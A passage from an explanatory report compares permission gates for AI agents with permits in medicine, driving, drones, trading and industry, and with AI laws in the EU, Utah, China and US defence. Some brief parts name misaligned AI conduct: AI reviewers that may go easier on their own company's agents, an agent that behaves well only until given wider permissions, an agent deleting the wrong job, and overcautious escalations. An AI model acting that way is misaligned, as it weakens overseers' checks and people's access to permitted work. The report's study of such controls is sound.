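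Two models from different companies might share fewer blind spots. The software company Assembled has one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic review low-risk code changes, as it explains in *Code review bottlenecks*. Vaughan (2026) discusses data suggesting that AI reviewers leave fewer comments on code from their own company's agents. Fewer comments do not necessarily mean more missed errors, so the benefit of using models from different companies remains uncertain.

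### The case for human approval

People may be better at noticing an unusual request than at judging the hundredth routine one. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63.6% said they look more closely at unexpected requests, and 76.6% said they do so when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges. But Anthropic's testers mostly missed a command that was both unexpected and dangerous, so an approval system cannot rely on this extra attention after a long run of routine approvals.

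A user can also have information that a reviewing model lacks. In another incident from Anthropic's log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the computing job with the most similar name. The reviewing model does not receive the results of the agent's search, so it cannot directly check whose job it is. The user might recognise a colleague's job at once.

Human approval also makes someone responsible for the action, so an employer or a court can ask that person why it went ahead. Holding them responsible is fair only if they had enough time and information to refuse.

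Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In March it described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for a user who already checks every action carefully. In its February study, it urged policymakers to make sure that people can intervene, instead of imposing rigid controls, according to a summary by ypyl (2026), *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use*. The ability to intervene is enough when someone can stop or reverse the action in time, but a payment or a deletion without a backup may be complete before anyone notices.

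A company can test whether its reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in agents' work and counting how many the reviewers catch. Planting harmful requests in the same way would give the company a direct estimate of c, the share of harmful actions its gate catches, provided the planted requests are as rare and as varied as real harmful ones. The paper also recommends choosing reviewers with the right expertise and dropping productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

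## What permit systems in other fields have achieved

Tests of AI gates and their reviewers have lasted hours or weeks. Medicine, transport, finance and heavy industry have used permits for years or decades and have recorded deaths, delays and financial losses. Some of these permits resemble an operating licence for an AI system, while others cover a single action.

| System | What needs a permit | Who decides | Time to a decision |
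|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Testing a drug on people, then selling it | The FDA | 30 days for trials; usually 6 to 12 months for sale |
| Self-driving cars in California | Each stage of testing, then commercial service | State agencies | Years, including the test miles |
| US drones near airports | A flight in controlled airspace | The aviation regulator, through private apps | Seconds, below a preset height |
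| US stock trading | Each order sent to an exchange | The broker's own software | Millionths of a second |
| Permit-to-work | Each hazardous maintenance job | A supervisor on site | Within a shift |

### Drug approval

An American drug company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people and again before it sells the drug. Trials may start 30 days after the application unless the FDA objects. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 100 people and looks for a safe dose. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to get an early indication of whether it works, and phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never get approved. Once a company applies to sell a drug, the FDA aims to review the evidence within 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs, plus two months at the start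 if the active ingredient is new.

The best-known example of harm that the system prevented is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Only about 17 of them were in the United States, where the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey did not approve the drug. Approval was then automatic after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and Kelsey kept the application open by repeatedly asking for more data. She was worried about nerve damage at first, but the delay also gave doctors abroad time to discover the birth defects. Even so, some 20,000 Americans received the drug from doctors in what the company called clinical testing, which needed no permission. In 1962, Congress ended automatic approval and gave the FDA control over trials.

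Slow approvals also cause deaths. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the US General Accounting Office. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took at most 56,000 years. The fees mostly allowed officials to read the same kind of evidence sooner, so the study is evidence for hiring enough reviewers, but not for relaxing the tests.

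Deadlines can make reviewers less careful. Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA disputed the data, but Nicholas Downing and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017 among 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 32% later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or an official safety notice. Even large trials miss many harms, so the FDA has to keep collecting reports after it approves a drug.

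The FDA also applies much the same statistical standard to very different diseases. By convention, a useless drug should have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones. They put the best threshold at about 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients, and at 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. An issuer of permits for AI agents would make the same mistake if it required as much evidence for issuing a refund as for deleting a database.

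### Self-driving cars in California

California requires separate permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for testing autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them commercially. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. For deployment, the DMV must find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define, as the law firm Covington (2026) points out.

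Test miles can reveal common faults but not rare ones. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it kills no more often than human drivers do. All companies with California testing permits together drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), so at that rate they would need about 30 years to reach 275 million.

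The permits limit what each company may do. WeRide, for example, may test without a driver only in San Jose and Santa Clara, in daytime and at up to 50 miles per hour, according to a list from the California DMV (2026). The list names 26 companies that may test with a safety driver, six that may test without one and four that may deploy vehicles commercially. Progress between stages can be slow. CBT News reports that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, drove more than 13 million test miles and obtained seven approvals between 2014 and 2023 before it could charge for driverless rides.

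The DMV depends on companies for much of its evidence, and this caused a problem after a crash in October 2023. Another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that the video it saw at a meeting the day after the crash ended at the first stop. Officials learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting.

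The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) lists misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, which in effect returned it to the first stage. The company said at the time that it had shared the full video. In November 2024, it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business the following month.

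The crash mattered more because a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, had allowed an unlimited expansion of driverless cars in San Francisco. The commission issues its own permits for passenger services. The city had asked it to impose safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

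The April 2026 rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions instead of suspending its whole permit. In November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a Bay Area freeway, and another appeared to try to pass a police vehicle that was slowing traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that from 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, but not from city streets, until the company shows it has fixed the problem.

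Waymo's cars had also driven into construction zones in May, and the company then made corrections that the DMV evidently found sufficient. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the November halt as the second that year. An issuer therefore needs its own test of whether a correction works before it restores a permit. The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped freeway driving in all five US areas where it had offered it, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*).

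Local emergency officials in California can also close an area to driverless cars by electronic message. Companies must then direct their fleets out of it within two minutes. The message withdraws permission for that area and leaves the rest of the permit in force.

Nobody has measured how many injuries the permits prevented. Waymo says its own data show 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Even if this figure is right, it also covers Waymo's cars in states with lighter rules, so it can't isolate the effect of California's permits. But the permits do change what companies put on the road. CBT News reports that Tesla ran a limited robotaxi service in Texas, while its service in the San Francisco Bay Area used human drivers with driver-assistance software. In October 2026, Tesla still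 had permission in California only to test with a safety driver.

### Britain's permits for driverless services

Britain divides the decision to permit a self-driving passenger service among several bodies. The Vehicle Certification Agency judges whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) assesses the passenger service. In *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*, DVSA asks for safety, incident and accessibility plans and evidence of the company's finances. Officials also visit the operation and inspect the vehicles before the service starts. A permit lasts at most five years, according to Digital Policy Alert.

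For a service that resembles a taxi, the local licensing authority must also consent. In London, this is Transport for London (TfL). The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the authority six weeks to answer. If it fails to answer, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. The government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), adds that the authority must accept or refuse the application as submitted, so any negotiation has to happen before then.

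Treating silence as consent protects applicants from an authority that never replies, but it also lets a service pass a check that nobody carried out. American drug law had this weakness until 1962. The British version is safer because the DVSA must still make its own decision afterwards. Most of the software gates for AI agents described earlier instead refuse a request when they get no answer. This is sensible for a payment that can wait, but it gives the issuer no reason to reply quickly.

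The permit scheme opened on 15 May 2026, but Uber and the British company Wayve avoided it when they launched London's first commercial self-driving service. They began carrying paying passengers on 3 September under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a licensed driver in the seat. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the new process by then. The government expects to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

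The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommends more local control, by giving Transport for London the power to issue the permits. The applicants rely on safety results from American cities, which the committee doubts will hold on London's roads.

### Drones

American drone pilots need permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly in controlled airspace, most of which surrounds airports. FAA staff once had to read each application, which could take weeks. Since 2017, a system called LAANC (Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability) has been able to process applications in seconds.

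LAANC is fast because air traffic specialists make most of the judgements in advance. They divide the area around an airport into squares about a mile across and set a maximum height for each, from zero to 400 feet. The pilot enters the place, time and height of a flight in an app from an FAA-approved company. If the height is within the limit and no temporary restriction applies, the software issues the authorisation. Pilots who want to fly above the limit, up to 400 feet, must apply at least 72 hours ahead, and a person decides.

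By 2022, LAANC had issued more than a million authorisations, which shows that it can handle the volume. Nobody knows how many collisions it prevented. An authorisation doesn't reserve the airspace, so several pilots can have permission for the same square at the same time. LAANC therefore has the same weakness as a payment gate that checks each transfer but keeps no running total.

It also lacks an enforcement point, since a drone can take off without permission. On 9 January 2025, a drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, where the FAA had banned drone flights. The aircraft landed safely with a hole in its wing but could not fly again for several days. That month, the manufacturer DJI removed software that had kept its drones out of many restricted areas in the United States and replaced it with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

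CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that drone flights beyond the pilot's sight still need an individual waiver in most cases. The FAA proposed a general rule for these flights, Part 108, in August 2025. It would let small fleets operate under a permit and require a more demanding certificate for larger ones.

That rule is late. The FAA missed a deadline of 1 February 2026 set by a presidential order, and the news site DroneXL (2026) blames a dispute over which aircraft must give way. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the proposal would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones. The final version went to the White House for review on 10 July. It was still there when the FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Software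 can apply a height limit in seconds, but pilots, companies and officials have argued for years about who should give way.

### Stock trading

Before an order reaches a US stock exchange, the broker's software must check it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted this requirement as Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 because some brokers had let customers' computers send orders directly under the broker's name. The software must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. Each broker sets its own limits. The broker must generally keep the checks under its own control, out of the customer's reach, and review them every year.

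Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, had been subject to the rule for about a year when it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, a technician installed new software on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers before trading began on 1 August 2012, but missed the eighth. Incoming orders activated disused code on that server. The code split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough. Knight had moved the function that kept count to another part of the system years earlier, so the server kept trading and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

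A gate that counted trades against customers' orders just before the exchange would have stopped this. Without a similar check, an AI agent can turn one approved payment into two. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nobody had connected it to software that could halt trading. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, and the old code then ran on those as well.

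The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. Later cases showed that brokers can nominally comply by setting limits too loose to be effective. The SEC found that Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Merrill's weak controls contributed to at least 15 market disruptions between 2012 and 2014, and the firm paid $12.5 million in 2016.

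A warning that a user can dismiss is a weaker safeguard than a fixed limit. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's software blocked $255 billion of it, but the trader let the rest through by dismissing a pop-up containing 711 warnings. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators, whose rules on such checks resemble the American one, fined Citigroup £61.6 million and criticised it for having no limit that would have rejected the whole order.

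Brokers don't have to publish how many mistaken orders their software stops, so the public record consists mostly of failures. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate what share of harmful orders the checks catch.

### Permit-to-work and Piper Alpha

On oil platforms and in chemical plants, workers need a written permit for dangerous jobs such as welding near fuel or opening a pipe. Staff first shut down and isolate the equipment, often with locks on the valves. A supervisor responsible for the equipment then issues the permit, usually for one shift. Operators may restart the equipment only after the workers have finished, signed the permit and returned it.

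Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea, had a permit system when explosions and fire killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, reconstructed the most likely cause. Day-shift workers had removed a safety valve from the pipework of a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. They could not finish that day, so they suspended the permit until the morning. In the evening, the platform's other pump stopped. The night shift knew about a separate permit to overhaul the first pump, but the overhaul had not begun, so they decided to restart that pump. Nobody had told them about the missing valve. Gas escaped around the plate and exploded.

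The permit for the valve existed but did not stop the restart. Staff kept suspended permits in a different office from the control room, and neither of the pump's two permits referred to the other. Cullen also found that workers routinely did not follow the written procedure, for example by leaving permits on a desk instead of handing them over in person. A worker had died on the same platform ten months earlier in an accident that also involved failures in permits and shift handover.

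Such weaknesses were common elsewhere. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reported in *Permit-to-work systems* that a third of accidents in the chemical industry were related to maintenance, and that missing or deficient permit systems were the largest single cause. In its survey of small and medium-sized chemical plants, two-thirds of permits did not adequately identify the hazards, and a quarter did not properly cover the return of equipment after the job. These figures suggest that good permits could prevent many accidents, but they do not compare plants with and without good permits.

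After Piper Alpha, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case for the regulator's acceptance, the same kind of document that California now demands for self-driving cars. Permits for AI agents raise the same problem as Piper Alpha's two pump permits whenever two agents work on one system. If one agent has permission to move a database and another has permission to restart it, both permits may be valid, but data is destroyed when both agents act. The gate has to look up open permits by the system they affect, and an unfinished job has to block other permits for that system until someone confirms that it is safe to use.

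### What AI agents could borrow

LAANC's method suits AI agents when one number captures most of the risk. A bank could set a maximum payment for each type of account and recipient, approve smaller payments automatically and send larger ones to a person. The method is harder to apply to emails or software changes, which have no obvious measure of risk comparable to a drone's height. Length would not work for emails, because even a two-line email can reveal a trade secret. The issuer would have to base limits on other facts, such as who receives the email and which files the agent has read.

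Staged expansion may work better for agents than for cars, because agents accumulate experience faster. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a company needs about 30,000 actions in a row without harm. The company in the earlier example, whose agents make 20,000 governed requests a day, would reach that number in a day and a half. But someone has to check whether each action was harmless, which would take 1,500 hours at three minutes each. The result would also apply only to the kinds of work in the trial, and it would not rule out that an agent behaves well only until it gets wider permissions.

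Private checks under a public rule would avoid sending every tool call to a government office. The trading cases suggest that the rule should include firm limits instead of warnings, running totals, a check at the last point before an action takes effect, and a regulator that examines the limits before an accident. Knight had a stronger reason to be careful than many operators of AI agents would have, because it bore the $460 million loss itself. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, patients suffer much of the harm, so a company may set its limits too loosely unless the penalties are large.

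### Conditions that AI agents lack

Software can change after approval, unlike a pill. California therefore requires a modified permit for seven kinds of change, such as a different level of automation or new days of operation, and each modification requires more test miles and documents. An equivalent list for AI agents would have to include a change of underlying model, but the model's developer may make that change, and the company that runs the agent may only learn of it afterwards.

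California can supervise 26 companies individually, but almost anyone can run an AI agent, and may run thousands of copies under different names. Drones are also cheap and have many operators. Even if most pilots follow the rules, a single one who doesn't can ground a firefighting aircraft. The places where agents act, such as banks, pharmacies and domain registrars, are far fewer than the possible agents, and each could refuse any request that arrives without a permit.

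Inspectors can also see a car, and California's police may impound one that runs under a suspended permit. A maintenance crew can padlock a valve, which works even if the next shift hasn't read the paperwork. An AI agent has no body to stop and may run in another country, so the nearest equivalent of the padlock is to withhold passwords and access keys from it.

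## Laws and programmes that already require permission for AI to act

Some governments already require permission for particular uses of AI, mostly where an error could take away someone's freedom, harm their health or kill them. The European Union requires it for police searches with live facial recognition, Utah for a prescription service, China for public chatbots and the US Department of Defense for autonomous weapons. By contrast, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (in effect from January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to disclose safety practices, report incidents or undergo audits, but not to obtain a permit.

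### Police use of live facial recognition in the EU

The EU's AI Act bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. This technology checks people's faces or other bodily features against a database from a distance, while they are still nearby. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for a suspect in certain serious crimes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes these exceptions as narrow.

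Even then, Article 5(3) requires police to obtain prior authorisation for each use from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding (*Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the text). This comes closer to an action permit than anything else in the Act. Police must give reasons, and the judge or authority may approve the request only if there is objective evidence, or at least clear indications, that the search is necessary and proportionate. The search must also be limited in duration, area and the people it targets.

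Suppose police want to scan faces at a railway station for six hours to find an abducted child. If a judge agrees, that permission does not let them continue the next day, move to the airport or look for pickpockets. But a single authorisation may cover a hundred thousand comparisons, and the judge does not see the individual matches.

In an emergency, police may start without authorisation. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation* limits this to cases where getting it beforehand is "effectively and objectively impossible". They must then request authorisation within 24 hours, according to *Prohibited AI Practices*. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

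This exception can turn prior authorisation into a review after the fact. A six-hour search could end 18 hours before the deadline for requesting permission, and deleting the data would not undo an arrest made in the meantime. The Act offers some protection by forbidding any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person if it is based solely on the system's output.

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, but police can use its exceptions only in countries whose national law provides for them. National law may also be stricter than the Act. A separate, looser rule for searches of recorded footage will apply later. It will let police looking for a suspect start a search and request authorisation up to 48 hours afterwards.

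### Two people to confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a gate after the software reports a match. Nobody may act on the identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

Suppose the station's cameras scan 100,000 people and the software wrongly matches 1 in 10,000, which produces ten false matches. If one officer checks them and wrongly confirms 20%, two innocent people face a police stop. A second officer who makes independent errors at the same rate would reduce the expected number to 0.4, but one who always agrees with the first would leave it at two. Police would also miss more true matches with a second check, because if each officer independently recognises 90% of them, both will confirm only 81%.

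The word "separately" is therefore essential, but the Act does little to guarantee that the two people check independently. Its recitals allow one of them to be the person operating the system. The rule also exempts police, migration, border and asylum work if the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match can do the most damage in these fields.

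### Conformity assessment for high-risk systems

The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and border control. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.

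For most of these uses, the provider assesses the system itself. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark found on many European products and registers the system in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to approve the system, so this is not a permit in the ordinary sense. It resembles the American rule that lets brokers set their own trading limits, a rule that worked badly where firms set the limits too loosely.

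Some AI systems need outside approval. A provider of biometric identification must use an independent assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied official European standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing approval process, which often involves a notified body too. A notified body can refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate, and the provider can appeal. Certificates last up to four years for stand-alone systems and up to five for products.

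The Act also requires a new assessment for any substantial modification to approved software, but not for changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment. A company can therefore let a system keep learning within limits that it set in advance.

None of these duties applies yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law amending the AI Act entered into force on 27 July (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards first. The two-person rule for biometric matches has also moved to December 2027, so Article 5(3) is the only one of these gates in operation.

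### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah gave Doctronic permission under its *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), which created the Office of AI Policy. The Office can suspend or relax rules for a company that wants to test a new use of AI. Before Doctronic, it had used this power for a mental health app for teenagers and for software that helps diagnose dental conditions (JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*).

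The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) waives the ban on prescribing without a licence. It also protects clinicians from professional discipline for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, and exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. It does not waive federal law, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

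Doctors had little say in the decision. In July, the Associated Press reported that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

The limits on what the AI may renew, described earlier, still apply. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to misuse the system. The Office concluded that the safeguards protect typical users, but that does not establish that they would stop a determined attacker.

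In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. For 9% of the AI's recommendations, the first physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed those, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two agreed with the AI.

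Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with human doctors. That figure is generous because it counts a case as agreement even if one of the two physicians objected.

The results give a rough idea of how well the AI works as a gate:

| Out of 100 cases | Physicians wanted more information or review | Physicians saw no need |
|---|---|---|
| AI escalated the case | 19 | 9 |
| AI recommended renewal | 2 if both had to object; 6 if the first physician's view counts | 70 or 66 |

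By this count, the AI caught between 75% and 90% of the cases that needed a doctor's attention, and it needlessly escalated 11% or 12% of the others. An unnecessary escalation takes up the patient's time, but they may still get the medicine. Some of the patients whose cases the AI missed would have been fine anyway. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic.

By the end of September, the AI had completed only about a quarter of all requests. This figure is hard to compare with the 72%, which probably excludes requests that failed before the AI could make a recommendation, for example because it could not read the label. Nonalgorithmic reports that in 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. Ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, are now checking the company's data for the state.

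These errors matter more once physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance. If doctors would query 3–9% of the AI's recommendations, as they did in the first five months, 1,000 renewals would include 30 to 90 such cases. A monthly check of 5–10% of renewals would find about two to nine of them, after the pharmacy had received the prescriptions.

The pilot was still in its first phase in August. The signed agreement requires physicians to review, after the fact, all renewals for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases. The Office's director can approve such a change in writing, in consultation with the licensing division.

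The company can also change the AI itself. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians had found it overcautious. The agreement anticipates regular updates but, unlike California's rules for self-driving cars, does not list which ones need fresh approval. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted product with less scrutiny than the product first received.

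Officials have tightened some conditions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, describes stronger requirements on health records, clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug from the list. In the slides, the state also asks for help with about 40 new pilot proposals. Vaidya reports that the three pilots approved in the autumn could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

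The draft bill of November 2026 would make permission a standing requirement for two classes of clinical AI: systems that act under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews the action, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. AI that only drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis would not need permission, as long as a clinician makes the decision. According to Nonalgorithmic, anyone who can in practice configure or disable a system in the two restricted classes could face a malpractice claim, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. The state is still asking for comments on the text.

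### China's filing system for public AI services

China requires permission when a company offers a generative AI service to the public. The rules, in force since August 2023, apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general-purpose chatbots. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file the results with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

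Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a provider makes two filings, one with the national office for its algorithm and one with the provincial office for its generative AI service. Although it is called a filing, the procedure works much like an operating licence because officials can test the service and withhold a filing number. A live product must display its number prominently.

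The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the national standard for these assessments, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its forerunner, a 2024 technical document, set exact pass marks. Testers asked the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it was supposed to answer.

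The Chinese tests limit unnecessary refusals, while Utah's agreement measures overcaution but sets no maximum. But they serve political censorship as well as safety. The forbidden content includes material that undermines the socialist system, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is unlikely to cause harm as the term is used elsewhere in this field.

The number of filed services has grown quickly:

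| Date | Generative AI services filed, in total |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| February 2026 | 796 |
| April 2026 | 868 |

The first two totals come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and the third from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The February figure comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. The April total adds the 72 new services reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

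Companies that build an application on someone else's filed model register through a simpler process with a local office. The regulator had registered 481 such applications by the end of February 2026 and added 49 in the next two months. This avoids testing the same model again for every product, but an application can add risks. For example, a travel-booking agent built on a filed chatbot can spend a customer's money, while the chatbot only produces text. The filing covers the service as a whole, so no official approves individual bookings.

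### Senior review of autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

Such a weapon needs approval twice, before formal development and before the armed forces begin to use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, will stop or ask the operator for further instructions.

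The directive does not require senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It also exempts supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attacks such as incoming missiles, where waiting for a person could be fatal. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

This permission covers a type of weapon rather than each attack. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every target. A commander could meet this standard by deciding where and for how long to activate a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

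The 2023 version was still in force in late February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in published terms of its agreement with the department. Officials could have changed it since, although a 2023 law requires them to notify Congress within 30 days of any change.

### Refusals and published results

A gate that approves every request may be useless, or its applicants may all be well prepared. To judge which is more likely, outsiders need to know how many requests the issuer refused and what happened after the approvals.

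| Permission | What it covers | How often the issuer refuses | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5(3) | One police search | National authorities must report the results of requests each year | Annual EU reports with combined figures |
| EU, conformity assessment | An AI system | Most providers will assess themselves | A partly public database of systems |
| Utah | An AI service | No rate available; about 40 proposals were awaiting evaluation | The agreement and summaries of results |
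| China | An AI service | Unpublished | Names of filed services |
| Directive 3000.09 | A type of weapon | Unpublished | Little; Congress receives an annual report on approvals and deployments |

Only the EU's rule on live facial recognition requires regular public reports on the issuer's decisions. These reports will combine many cases, so readers may learn, for example, that judges refused 5% of requests, but not why. The reports must also leave out sensitive details of police operations.

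China's list includes only successful applications, so readers can't tell whether its 868 services came from 900 applications or 5,000. Even a count of refusals would miss any company that abandoned its application after an official's informal warning.

Utah has published far more about individual decisions, including how often its AI was overcautious. But nobody has compared the pilot's patients with similar patients who renewed their prescriptions through a doctor, so the state cannot tell whether the AI causes more medication errors than ordinary renewals, or whether easier access prevents more harm than the errors cause.

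## Case reports from 2026: a model halted by a licence rule, and agents that exceeded their authority

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force a frontier model off the market altogether. Ten days earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

### The executive order of 2 June

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal officials 60 days to write classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers of such models could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", and could choose those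 partners together with officials.

Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, had pushed for a voluntary system because he feared the biggest laboratories would capture a licensing regime, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June.

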